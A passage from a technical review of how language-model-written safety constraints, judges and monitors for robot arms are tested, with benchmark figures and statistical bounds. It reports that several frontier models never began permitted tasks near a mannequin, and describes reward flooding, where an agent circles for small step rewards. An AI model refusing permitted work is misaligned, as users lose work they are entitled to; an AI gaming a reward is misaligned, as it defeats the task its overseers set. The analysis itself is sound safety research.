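*HazardArena* (2026) tested the judge more directly, with a vision-language model that allows or refuses a robot's action. It used two open-weight models from the Qwen family, both well behind the current best:

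| Judge and its input | Unsafe scenes caught | Safe scenes wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, image and text | 83.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, text only | 91.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, image only | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image and text | 86.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text only | 100% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image only | 100% | 100% |

Adding the image to the text reduced false alarms but made both models miss more hazards. This weakens the argument that having the current image makes a model safer. The text included a description of the planned interaction, which may have made the task easier than it would be in practice.

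The policy also casts some doubt on the claim that nobody can list the hazards. RoboRisk's 92 simulated tasks are variations on 19 base scenes, and each scene falls under at least one of the 13 rules. The rules include ones for flames near paper, dangerous objects within a child's reach and repeated doses of medicine. With LEASH, the benchmark therefore tests whether models can apply a known rule to a new picture, which is useful, but easier than noticing a danger that nobody wrote down. The baseline runs, which had higher harm rates, come closer to testing whether models notice unlisted dangers. None of the trials tested generated constraint code as an alternative, though other experiments have compared code with repeated model queries.

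### What no harm in 13 runs can establish

If the true rate of harm is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in 13 runs is (1 − p)¹³. This stays above 5% until

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.21.$$

Causing no harm in 13 runs on the physical arm is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. GPT-6 Astra's improvement from 2 harmful runs to none could also be luck. If its true rate with LEASH were still 2 in 13, it would complete 13 runs without harm about 11% of the time. The evidence is stronger across all five planners, whose harmful runs fell from 22 to 5 out of 65, although they all faced the same 13 scenes.

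The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's 276 harmless runs in simulation gives an upper limit of 1.1%. That is too low, because the runs are variations on 19 base scenes, and each variation keeps its base scene's layout and hazard. If all the runs based on one scene turned out the same way, there would be only 19 independent results, and the limit would be about 15%. The right figure for scenes like these is somewhere in between.

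Two of the 13 physical tasks required working near a person, represented by a mannequin: moving a cleaver around a hand, and putting a knife down close to one. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task, with or without LEASH. When an object such as a phone replaced the mannequin's arm, the same models started work at once. Zhu and colleagues suspect that safety rules built into the models make them overly cautious around people. Runs of these two tasks count towards the harmless total, even though the arm never began the manipulation in most of them.

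## Can generated constraint code be checked before use?

People can read constraint code, run it and compare it with recorded accidents before the arm moves, which is one of the main arguments for having a language model write code. LEASH's reviewer, by contrast, judges an action only when the planner proposes it, so nobody can test that judgment in advance. In practice, the checks on constraint code are often limited. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of verifying robot behaviour and lists two approaches to checking code written by a language model: ranking it by a task score, as *Eureka* does, or testing only that it runs.

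Different checks catch different mistakes. The code that keeps a cup of water away from a laptop could go wrong in at least five ways:

| Mistake in the code | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled variable name | Running the code once |
| x and y swapped | Positions that a person has labelled safe or unsafe |
| A penalty that shrinks as the danger grows | A formal rule that the penalty must never shrink |
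| A penalty weight that is too low | The path that the planner returns |
| No mention of the open book beside the laptop | A reader who knows the scene |

### Code that runs

Even basic checks of generated code are worthwhile. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) notes that robot controllers generated in one attempt often contain syntax errors, crash or violate safety requirements.

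*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check programs that tell a robot what to do, and much of the approach would carry over to constraint code. The language model writes in a small robot language with commands such as `goto` and `grasp`. A compiler checks the spelling and grammar, then checks that every variable exists, that numbers are in range and that commands come in a workable order. For example, `goto` is invalid until the robot has started its mapping software.

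While the robot is running, a second checker compares each command with the current map, so `forward 3` fails if there is a wall two metres ahead, and `grasp` fails if the object is out of reach. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot drives to the nearest reachable point on the map, looks around and checks again. When a check fails, the model receives the cause of the error and can try again up to five times.

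This method succeeded on 80% to 93% of 15 household tasks with a real mobile robot, depending on the language model. Running the model's Python without checks succeeded on 20% to 40%, and having the model write its own checks into the program succeeded on 33% to 53%. Nie and colleagues found that these checks were often incomplete and missing from critical commands. A model that omits a hazard from its constraint code will probably also omit it from the tests it writes for that code.

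Success here meant that the program ran without errors, collisions or planning failures. A program could meet that standard without doing what the person wanted. If a model swapped x and y in `over_laptop`, the function would still compile, accept the right inputs and return true or false.

### Testing a cost function on recorded states

Labelled examples can expose a swap like that. Xue and colleagues built their method, PROCO, around such a test. It trains a policy from recordings, without letting the robot experiment. Since people avoid recording accidents, the data contain few or no unsafe states, so PROCO also uses a written description of what is unsafe. A language model converts this description into a function that returns 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. The researchers prompt the model to make the function slightly more conservative than the rule, so that it also flags states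 close to a violation.

Each candidate function then goes through these steps:

1. Software runs it on up to 100 known unsafe samples. It must flag every one. If it misses any, the model is told the accuracy and rewrites the function.
2. Software runs it on the safe recordings. It must flag between 10% and 30% of them. Otherwise the model is told the percentage and rewrites the function.
3. If no candidate has passed after ten queries, PROCO adopts the best one anyway, preferring the highest accuracy on the unsafe samples and then the share of flagged safe data closest to the range.

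Both tests are needed. A function that always returns 1 would catch every unsafe sample, but a policy trained on it would learn that everything is forbidden, so the 30% ceiling rules it out. The unsafe samples rule out a function that always returns 0, which would pass the ceiling because it never raises a false alarm.

The 10% floor is less obvious because it rejects code that is exactly right. Suppose the table measures 1 m by 0.8 m, and the safe recordings cover all of it evenly except for the laptop. `over_laptop` would flag every unsafe position and no safe ones, so PROCO would send it back. Adding a margin of d metres on each side of the laptop flags d + 4d² square metres of the 0.74 m² of safe table. The margin must be about 6 to 14 cm to flag 10% to 30% of the safe data.

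That is a sensible margin for a cup of water, but it depends on where the recordings come from. If half of them came from the other end of the room, the same range would require a margin of about 10 to 23 cm, even though carrying water near the laptop would be no more dangerous.

Something similar happened in one of PROCO's own tasks, in which a simulated robot pushes a box and must stay at least 0.3 m from hazards. The first function used 0.3 m for hazards and flagged 2% of the safe data. The second used 0.6 m and flagged 40%, and the third used 0.45 m and passed. The model also adjusted a separate distance for pillars each time. According to a comment in the final code, the thresholds were tuned to give 10% to 30% false positives, so 0.45 m came from that quota and has no physical justification.

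In another task, testing on recorded data exposed a problem that a reader would probably have missed. A simulated two-legged robot had to keep its speed below 2.3415. The model's first function flagged any speed within 5% of the limit, which looks cautious, but it caught only 98 of the 100 unsafe samples. A 10% margin caught 99, and a 15% margin caught them all. The recordings include only the speed at the end of each time step, and the robot could have been moving faster during the step.

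The fallback in step 3 is the weakest part of the design because it allows a function that has missed known unsafe states to be used in training, when the system could instead stop and ask a person. Xue and colleagues suggest involving people as future work.

### What 100 caught samples can prove

By the same calculation as for LEASH's harmless runs, a function that catches 100 independent samples could still miss, at 95% confidence, a share of unsafe states of up to

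$$1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03.$$

To bring this limit of 3% down to 0.1%, it would have to catch about 3,000 samples without a miss.

The 3% limit is optimistic if the samples are not independent. Successive moments from one near-accident are almost duplicates. If the 100 samples came from ten incidents and the function treated all samples from the same incident alike, there would be only ten independent results, and the limit would be 26%.

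PROCO also uses the same samples for feedback and for the final decision. With the two-legged robot, the model widened the margin until the function caught all 100 samples, so the perfect score was partly a result of the procedure. If the model had written all ten candidates in advance, the limit for whichever one passed would be about 5%. The true limit could be higher because each rewrite responds to earlier results on the same samples. Using 50 samples for feedback and the other 50 for a single final test would fix this. Passing that test would give a limit of 5.8%, which is looser than 3% but valid if the samples are independent.

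Adding more recordings of the same hazards doesn't test the code on hazards they leave out. A hundred recordings of water above a laptop can't be used to check whether the code forbids holding a lit candle under a balloon. This is a bigger problem for a household arm than for PROCO's robots, which face one or two kinds of hazard per task. Engineers could stage some of the missing examples safely, for instance by holding an empty cup above an old laptop and labelling it as full.

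Coding agents already use labelled examples on real robots to recognise success rather than to check constraints. In *ENPIRE* (2026), they write a function that decides whether the robot has completed a task such as inserting a pin, and tune it on a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. A failed insertion is easy to record, unlike a spill. The safety limits in *ENPIRE* are separate from this function and end the attempt immediately if the robot leaves a fixed range of positions and motions.

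### From a tested cost function to a policy

A correct cost function still misses some dangerous states. If the cup is 5 cm from the laptop and moving toward it too fast to stop, `over_laptop` returns false even though a violation is already unavoidable. Recordings are likely to contain many such states if a person stopped the robot just before each accident, and the function would label all of them safe.

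PROCO finds these states with a dynamics model, a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Xue and colleagues train seven networks on the recordings and keep the best five. Starting from a recorded state, the current policy chooses an action, PROCO adds random noise to it, and each of the five networks predicts the next state. If the generated function flags any of the predictions, PROCO labels the move unsafe. It adds these predicted violations to the training data and discards the other predicted moves. It also relabels the original recordings with the generated function. Another network then learns which states lead to unavoidable violations, and the policy learns to stay out of those states.

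The networks look only one step ahead because their errors build up. Looking five steps ahead raised the average cost from 0.60 to 4.41, mostly because of the navigation tasks. This one-step limit is the main reason for asking for a conservative function. If the cup is 10 cm from the laptop and moves 5 cm closer per step, a 6 cm margin puts it in the flagged region after one step. Without a margin, the networks would have to look three steps ahead to find the violation.

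If the generated function omits a hazard, it classifies imagined moves into that hazard as safe, so PROCO discards them and the policy never learns to avoid the hazard.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmarks. Twelve involve navigation and five involve speed limits for robots that run or swim. None involves a robot arm. They added PROCO to three existing methods for learning safe policies from recordings:

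| Method | Mean cost, without and with PROCO | Safe tasks out of 17 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The costs are scaled by ten, and a task counts as safe if its cost is 1 or less. That presumably allows an average of ten unsafe time steps per episode, so this standard is much looser than the zero-violation target used in training.

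The fall in reward is also large. On a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 1 is the best, FISOR and PROCO together had a reward of 0.03 or lower on six of the 17 tasks, so some of the added safety probably came from robots that achieved very little.

Removing the two tests on the generated function raised the mean cost of FISOR with PROCO from 0.60 to 1.45 and reduced the number of safe tasks from 15 to eight. The mean reward was almost the same, at 0.15. Allowing more rounds of feedback lowered the mean cost, from 1.35 with a maximum of one round to 0.90 with five and 0.60 with ten. Keeping the tests but no longer asking for a conservative function raised the cost to 1.51. These are averages over three training runs, and results on single tasks varied a lot.

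There were also some failures despite the good averages. On the two-legged robot, adding PROCO raised the cost from 0 to 2.08 with LSPC and from 0.39 to 2.83 with CAPS. A function can do well on recorded states but still contribute to a less safe policy, so engineers need to test the trained policy too.

### Checking code against a specification

A specification can cover every input, not just the particular points tested by labelled samples. For example, a useful specification is that a penalty must never fall as the danger rises, which *Eureka*'s reversed spin penalty would violate. For simple code, a theorem prover such as Z3 can prove that such a property holds for all inputs. For more complicated code, software can search thousands of random inputs for a counterexample.

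In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used both methods on 174 controllers that a language model had written for a simulated steel-rolling mill. The checks took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, and the prover established the key safety properties for all 174. Yet the best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with 4 for a simple hand-written one. The specifications covered the controller's commands but not the resulting forces. The best controller also stalled under unfamiliar conditions, because no specification required it to make progress.

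A proof is therefore useful only if someone specified the right property to prove. Wan and colleagues add that formal guarantees hold only if the robot's estimate of the scene and its model of the physics are also accurate. The prover usually works on a logical translation of the code, and a bug in the translation can produce a valid proof about the wrong program. STPR's search has a similar limit because it enforces the forbidden region as the language model wrote it, including any mistakes.

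Some workplaces already have written safety rules that could serve as specifications. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a language model to translate laboratory rules into a form with six fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the form gives:

- the type of rule: chemical incompatibility;
- the substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite;
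- the actions it applies to: pouring, transferring and mixing;
- the condition: the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance;
- the severity: high;
- the response: block the action.

A compiler rejects forms with missing fields, unknown substances or conditions it can't process. It turns the rest into guards that check each action before a simulated robot carries it out. A form with six short fields is also much easier for a chemist to review than a page of Python.

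These checks show that a form is usable, but not that it matches the rule. On rules from unfamiliar sources, the model's condition exactly matched the human label only 23.1% of the time, though some of the differences may have been harmless. Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. This drop shows the value of better translation rather than of adding guards, because both figures come from systems with guards. The higher figure is for a small model without special training, and the lower is for the same model after fine-tuning, with restrictions on its output and a rule-based step for recognising substances.

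A separate test distinguished translation errors from gaps in the form itself. Guards based on the best model's translations caught 41 of 70 scripted unsafe scenarios, and guards based on the human labels caught 54. Translation errors therefore accounted for 13 of the model's 29 misses. The other 16 needed kinds of check that the system did not have, such as tracking the heat from a reaction. All of this was in simulation, where the guards could read the exact contents and temperature of every container. On a real bench, the robot would have to estimate them.

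### Testing rewards by training on them

A specification can't establish whether a reward will teach the robot anything. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by pausing training, copying the half-trained policy and briefly training each copy on a different candidate reward. It then compares the copies on the same measure of success.

The main test used a simulated arm that had to open a cabinet. Early in training, the reward rankings were unstable or put a reward with generous partial credit first. Later, a stricter reward closer to the real task consistently ranked first. A test early in training could therefore have rejected the reward that was best in the long run.

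Based on this finding, Wu and colleagues trained briefly on the generous reward and then switched to the strict one. The arm's peak success score was 0.389, compared with 0.215 for training on the strict reward throughout, and its final score was 0.163, compared with 0.022. The extra computation required for the comparisons could explain some of the gain in the peak. With the same extra training on the strict reward alone, the peak rose to 0.339, but the final score was still 0.019.

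People designed those rewards. The same schedule raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of rewards written by a language model, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with a second set. Every method failed at a cube-stacking task, so that test can't be used to rank them.

Safety penalties are probably even harder to test this way. A policy that can't yet lift the cup will never carry it over the laptop, so a correct penalty, a reversed one and no penalty would all give the same result. The test is useful only once the policy is good enough to cause the harm. It also needs a measure of harm, because Wu and colleagues compare policies only on success.

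### Checking the motion itself

A planner combines many terms, and a fault can come from how they are combined. In the earlier cup example, doubling the weight on reaching the coaster made the robot carry the water over the keyboard, although the laptop term had not changed. A check on the finished path would catch this whatever the cause.

MIT CSAIL's *Teaching a robot its limits to complete open-ended tasks safely* describes PRoC3S, a 2024 system that tests a language model's plan in a simulator and asks for a new plan if the robot can't carry it out. In simulation, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts at drawing stars and eight of ten at drawing letters. In *RoboCritics* (2026), five small programs examine the motion that the model's code produces and give feedback to the person using the robot. One program issues a warning if the arm sweeps through more than half of the permitted workspace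 and reports an error if the arm leaves it. The person can use these messages to judge and revise the code without working out the arm's path from the code itself.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for checking motion. A coding agent attempted 32 simulated tasks ten times each. Each task included one obstacle that the prompt prohibited the agent from touching, and moving the obstacle more than 1 mm counted as a collision. The agent used GPT-6 Astra with a library of previously learned skills and a trained grasping policy. It completed the task in 50.0% of runs, avoided the obstacle in 34.4% and did both in 18.8%.

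In one run, the agent had to put orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. It mentioned the bottle in its reasoning but then planned a straight line through it. The skill library made avoidance worse. Its skills came from scenes without obstacles, and the agent tended to replay them unchanged. Without the library or the grasping policy, the model avoided the obstacle in 62.5% of runs, partly because it often failed before reaching it, and completed the task safely in 30.9%.

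Xu and colleagues check the robot's route with software outside the language model. A vision model first draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the agent proposes a series of waypoints. The software rejects the route if the gripper or its load would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the agent must then propose another. The same check runs before each segment of the motion, and the agent plans again if the arm gets stuck.

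The route ends just above the object, so a separate safeguard covers the grasp or release. If an obstacle is within 2 cm of where the gripper will be, the gripper approaches from the side furthest from the obstacle. If no side is clear, the gripper turns so its fingers open alongside the obstacle and then moves straight down.

| GPT-6 Astra with skills | Completed the task | Avoided the obstacle | Both |
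|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| Contact safeguard only | 56.9% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| Route check only | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| Both | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

The safeguards made the agent safer and also more successful at its tasks, probably because it makes a new plan when a route is rejected instead of halting. In tests on a real arm with the older GPT-5.5, covering two tasks of 20 trials each, the safeguards raised collision avoidance from 45.0% to 82.5% and task success from 27.5% to 65.0%.

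The agent still hit the obstacle in about 8% of simulated runs and 18% of real ones. The route check uses approximate boxes and tests only for closeness to a named obstacle, not for semantic hazards. An engineer could add `over_laptop` to the check, but if the planner uses the same function, any error in it would affect both. The check can catch such an error only if its rule comes from another source, such as a person or a separately written specification.

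## What goes wrong in unusual scenes

Most checks on constraint code assume that the scene resembles the one the code was written for. Even if every line of `over_laptop` is correct, a cloth covering the laptop can cause the robot to carry water over it.

A robot that uses an avoidance map to carry a cup past a laptop needs five things to go right. The language model has to name the laptop as a hazard, the detector has to find it, the map has to cover the whole laptop and allow for the size of the cup, the penalty has to outweigh the benefit of a shorter path, and these conditions have to hold until the cup reaches the coaster. If each step succeeds 95% of the time given that the earlier ones did, the robot protects the laptop in only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of scenes.

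These failures are also easy to overlook, unlike a failure to detect the object the arm should pick up, which leaves the gripper closing on air. When a detector misses a hazard, the arm takes a shorter path and finishes sooner, so a test that measures only task success can reward the mistake. Kim and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which an early error in interpreting the scene can stay hidden while each step looks competent, and become apparent only at a later contact.

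Each step can fail in a variant of the cup-and-laptop scene. All five variants are invented:

| Where the hazard drops out | Constructed scene |
|---|---|
| The model never names it | A cloth covers the closed laptop, and nobody mentions it |
| The detector misses it | A person mentions the laptop, but the camera sees only cloth |
| The map has the wrong extent | The cup is tall and tilts |
| Other costs outweigh the penalty | Stacks of plates on both sides lengthen the detour |
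| It arrives after the model wrote the code | A cat jumps onto the table halfway through |

### Which part of VoxPoser fails

Huang and colleagues sorted VoxPoser's errors by the component responsible, using a simulation that gave them exact object positions and physics for comparison. A specification error is a wrong map or parameter from the language model. A perception error comes from the vision models, and a dynamics error comes from the component that predicts how objects move when the robot pushes them.

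VoxPoser had the lowest specification error of the three methods compared. The comparison slightly favours it, because the trained network turned camera images into a cost map without a separate perception component, so all its perception mistakes counted as specification errors. On the real arm, perception caused most of the errors. The detector was sensitive to how objects were positioned at the start, and it found parts of objects less reliably than whole ones.

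VoxPoser's instructions named whatever the robot had to avoid, so an overlooked hazard could not appear as a specification error. Its results therefore don't show that language models seldom overlook hazards.

### A hazard that nobody names

If the laptop is under a cloth and the instruction doesn't mention it, the model's input includes only a cup, a cloth and a coaster. The model then writes no penalty for the laptop, and nothing later in the pipeline can add one.

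*HazardArena* isolates the knowledge needed at this step by pairing scenes that require the same motion and differ only in meaning. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. A collision checker would treat both placements alike. In an equivalent pair for the cup, the robot would carry it along the same path over the laptop, once full of water and once full of dry pasta.

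The benchmark's main test used four policies trained only on the safe task in each pair. As they improved on the safe tasks, they also became better at carrying out the dangerous ones. The strongest, π0, completed 36% of safe tasks and 33% of dangerous ones in simulation. The 33% figure understates the danger, since π0 nearly caused the harm in 61% of dangerous runs and often failed only because of a fumbled grasp or slight misalignment. On a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction, it completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of dangerous ones.

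Those policies had no constraint code, and nobody in that study tested any. But picking out the dangerous scenes, as the benchmark's vision-language judge had to do, takes much the same knowledge as writing a rule against them. Given both image and text, Qwen3-VL-32B caught these shares of each type:

| Type of hazard | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Electrical, fire, privacy | 100% |
| Harm to people | 93% |
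| Food | 75% |
| Chemical | 73% |
| Property, such as throwing away a wallet | 0% |

Water near a laptop is therefore a favourable example, since electrical hazards are among those the model recognises best. A model that doesn't recognise a wallet in a bin as a problem is unlikely to write a penalty for it. However, the 0% may reflect a failure on a specific case rather than on a whole type of hazard. The main suite has only ten pairs of tasks for seven types of hazard, so if the judge was given the same pairs, some types had just one pair.

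*IMBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning for robots, reports more encouraging results on hidden information. Vision-language models scored 90% to 98% on a task in which they had to push an object aside to reveal what it was hiding. However, that task gave them a reason to look, whereas a robot carrying a cup to a coaster has no reason to lift a cloth. No model reliably worked out that its camera image was mirrored, which was a less obvious hidden fact.

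### A hazard that the detector misses

Now suppose the person says that there is a laptop under the cloth. The model names the hazard and writes sensible code:

```python
for laptop in detect('laptop'):
    covered = laptop['occupancy_grid'].any(axis=2)
    avoidance_map[covered] = 1
```

The camera image still shows only cloth. If `detect` returns an empty list, the loop never runs, the map stays at zero and the arm carries the water straight across. The earlier version of this code, which used `detect('laptop')[0]`, would crash on an empty list, which is better here because the arm would not move. The code could instead deliberately stop the arm and ask a person whenever the detector fails to find something the model named.

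The safeguard does not help if the detector returns the wrong object. If the detector mistakes a closed book at the other end of the table for the laptop, the penalty goes in the wrong place on the map and the software reports no problem.

Later tests of VoxPoser suggest that its perception errors are hard to fix by adding components. *VLABench* (2024), a simulated manipulation benchmark, ran VoxPoser with an extra image-perception module. The module raised success on tasks that depend on spatial perception but lowered it overall, because it introduced new errors. The system still misidentified many objects after further tuning. In *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), which tests robots in deliberately altered scenes, people first labelled the simulated objects with the names used in the instructions. VoxPoser therefore did not need a detector to match names to objects, so the test does not measure how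 often that matching fails.

More recent evidence about clutter comes from trained policies, which use no map. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), success at picking up a partly hidden object fell by more than half when five or more other objects stood close to it. In a sample of 200 scenes, almost the entire drop came from robots going for the wrong object. *RoboPRO* (2026) found that the main danger added by clutter was that the arm would hit other objects along its path, rather than fixed furniture. Instructions rarely mention such objects, so a map-based system would have to name and find each one itself.

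None of these tests measures how often the map omits a hazard that the model has named. Researchers could measure this easily in simulation, where the true position of every hazard is known.

### The wrong shape

Even when the detector finds the laptop, the avoidance map may cover too little of it or not account for the size of the cup in the gripper. VoxPoser's planner tracks a single point, usually the gripper, so an engineer has to add a margin around the laptop to allow for the cup.

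Suppose the margin is 6 cm. The gripper holds a cup 8 cm wide at its base, and the arm tilts it by 15° towards the laptop. For a cup of height h, the far edge of the rim is then this far from the gripper's axis, in centimetres:

$$h\sin 15^\circ + 4\cos 15^\circ.$$

For a cup 8 cm tall, this distance is 5.9 cm, just within the margin. For a cup 20 cm tall, it is 9.0 cm, so the rim hangs 3 cm over the keyboard even though the map shows the gripper in a safe place. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' method checks a box around the held object, so it would detect the overhang if it measured the cup correctly.

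The map can also get the laptop's outline wrong, because a depth camera measures only the surfaces that face it. If a cereal box hides half the laptop, the map may mark only the other half. The best available evidence comes from grasping. In *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a robot that estimated the unseen part of an object's shape picked it up in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 3 of 10 for a method that depended on the camera's view. With a drill, the first method succeeded in 4 of 5 trials and the second in none.

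A wrong shape is noticed immediately in grasping because the object slips, but it may go unnoticed for a long time in an avoidance map. None of the trials of VoxPoser or the later hazard maps isolated this kind of error, so we can only guess how it affects safety.

### A penalty that loses

If a tall stack of plates stands on each side of the laptop, the arm has to go 30 cm out from the centre line to get round. This lengthens the detour as much as doubling the laptop's width did, so a penalty weight of 1 is again too low, and the robot carries the water over the laptop even though neither the laptop nor its code has changed. Clutter tends to weaken soft penalties because it makes detours longer. A new hazard can also weaken the existing penalties in VoxPoser's map through rescaling. Longer detours and rescaling do not weaken hard limits.

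*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in training, where one part of a generated reward outweighs another. It uses nine grid worlds, where an agent does things like fetching a key and opening a door, and four tasks in which simulated robots run, hop or reach for a point. None of these are manipulation scenes.

The study found two common failures. One was reward flooding, in which small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. The other was incorrect use of the software interface, such as using the wrong number for an action or a data field that does not exist. More rarely, the generated reward was too weak to affect learning.

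To catch these failures, Wang and colleagues train briefly on each reward function, using 500 episodes in the grid worlds. They suspect flooding if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, and a weak reward if the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. The language model then receives its code, the results and any warning, and rewrites the function up to three times.

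| Success rate after training | Door and key | Key in a corridor | Gap in a lava strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated reward | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% |
| First attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| After repair | 97.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| Reward written by people | 100% | 29.2% | 63.1% |

The lava task is the only grid world built around avoiding a hazard, and the first generated reward did much worse there than no generated reward. Repair recovered some of the loss, reaching 54.4%, compared with 64.4% without a generated reward. With ten runs per condition, the remaining gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the generated reward helped.

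Much of the gain on the other two tasks came from general advice. When the model received only the numbers, success was 68.6% on the door task and 11.5% on the corridor task. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without identifying which one had occurred, raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%.

The tests also gave false alarms. Success was not defined for the running and hopping robots, so their success rate was always zero and the software warned of flooding in every round. In response, the model removed parts of the reward that were working. *Eureka*'s search could lose a hazard penalty in a similar way.

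### A hazard that arrives late

The model wrote its code when the table held a cup, a laptop and a coaster. Halfway through the task, a cat jumps up and sits beside the laptop, under the detour. VoxPoser keeps running the stored code on new images, but none of it refers to cats. An ordinary collision check might keep the arm from touching the cat, but it would not stop the arm from carrying a cup of hot tea over it.

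Asking the model for new code takes time. If the cup moves at 0.2 m/s and an answer takes two seconds, the cup travels 0.4 m, more than half of the 0.7 m detour. The arm therefore has to slow down or stop while it waits, and other software has to detect when the scene has changed enough to justify another request.

VoxPoser's trials with disturbances moved targets and obstacles that were already part of the task, rather than adding new ones. Cho and colleagues' comparison of old and current maps comes closer to testing new objects, but it used a walking robot and mainly tested whether known objects had moved. Zhu and colleagues did introduce new hazards during a task, but their system has no constraint code. How well generated code copes with objects that appear during a task is therefore untested.

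### Rules written with perfect information

A simulator can remove the perception problem because software can read the exact position of every object. Even then, people who write safety rules need a surprising amount of detail.

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to monitor simulated robots in kitchens and on tabletops. The rules can refer to the order of events, and they use exact positions, speeds and contacts. The working system expands ten short rules into 20, built from 52 true-or-false conditions.

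One of the ten rules requires the robot to keep a stable grasp on an object until it releases it. A literal check of this rule records a violation if the recording ends while the robot is still holding the object properly, because the release never comes. It can also miss a violation when the object slips out of the gripper and lands on something, by counting the slip as a release. Contact readings also flicker, so a firmly held object can appear to leave the gripper for a single frame. The working system splits the rule in two, ignores changes in the grasp that last less than five frames, and treats 3 cm of slip between frames as a loss of stability.

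Such tolerances can hide accidents. The collision rule counts forbidden contact only if it lasts more than 20 frames, or one second, so a quick knock that topples a glass would not count as a violation.

In recordings of people operating the robots, reviewers confirmed all 81 violations the monitor had flagged and found no violations in 19 cases it had passed. This is good evidence that the monitor seldom raises false alarms in such recordings. The evidence that it seldom misses violations is much weaker, because even if the 19 cases were a random sample, up to about 15% of passed cases could be violations, at 95% confidence.

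Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, built 200 household tasks with similar monitors. Three of their definitions show how much depends on the details:

- A container of liquid stops counting as upright when it tilts by more than 15°. For other objects the limit is 30° or 45°, depending on the task.
- Liquid counts as spilled once the container has lost more than 15% of it. A cup with 300 ml of water could drip 45 ml onto a keyboard without a recorded spill.
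- An object counts as dropped only when it falls to about floor level, so a cup that lands on the laptop has not been dropped.

These may be reasonable choices for those tasks, but they would be poor rules for protecting a laptop. Peng and colleagues also wrote a check for passing over a forbidden zone, which is what the cup and laptop example requires, but none of the released tasks uses it. They point out that a run counts as "safe" if it breaks none of the encoded rules, which does not make the behaviour safe in general.

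Simulated violation rates may also be a poor guide to real ones. Peng and colleagues compared three policies in simulation and on a physical arm under 12 matched conditions, with 30 runs each. Task success was strongly correlated between the two (r = 0.91), but violation rates were not (r = 0.09). With only 12 points, the true correlation for violation rates could still be as high as about 0.6. Some of the mismatch may also arise because a person judged the physical runs by eye, while software judged the simulated ones.

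### What stronger models fix

Several of these results come from models that are weak by current standards. VoxPoser used the 2023 version of GPT-4 with a separate detector, and the judge in HazardArena was a mid-sized open-weight model. Stronger models miss fewer hazards. In the preliminary test by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, GPT-6 missed about half as many as GPT-4o.

Stronger models can also write better rewards at the first attempt. Wang and colleagues gave three models a fuller description of the interface, and none of the evaluated functions used a wrong action or a missing field. On the corridor task, first attempts by Claude Opus 5 led to 84.2% success, compared with 52.1% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With the fuller description, repair no longer made a statistically reliable difference for any model. The comparison did not repeat the lava task, so it is unclear whether a stronger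 model would have avoided the damage there.

Seeing the table helps a model name the objects on it. For example, the model may suspect that a flat, rectangular lump under a cloth is a laptop. But finding the right object remains difficult. *MotorMind* (2026), in which general vision-language models control an arm without robot-specific training, traces most failures to picking the wrong object or location, misjudging whether a task is finished, and repeating motions that do not work. A model can also name a hazard and still fail to avoid it. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra mentioned the wine bottle and then planned a path through it.

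Some of the errors have little to do with the language model. Even with a better model, a depth camera could not measure the far side of a laptop, and the model could not write a penalty for a cat that had not yet entered the scene. Engineers can treat unseen space as dangerous, as RECAST does when it rejects paths that lie entirely over ground the camera cannot see. That would help with the laptop half hidden by a cereal box, but not with the one under the cloth, because the camera can see the cloth and the space would not count as unseen.

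## Written code and direct judgment compared

Neither generated code nor a model's direct judgment can protect a laptop that no camera sees. To find out which works better in other scenes, researchers have to give both the same job, and published comparisons easily confuse three different jobs:

- drawing a path, which means producing the coordinates the robot will follow;
- scoring an object, for example rating how badly a wine glass tolerates contact, as IMPACT does;
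- judging an action, which means saying whether a proposed or current motion is safe, as LEASH does.

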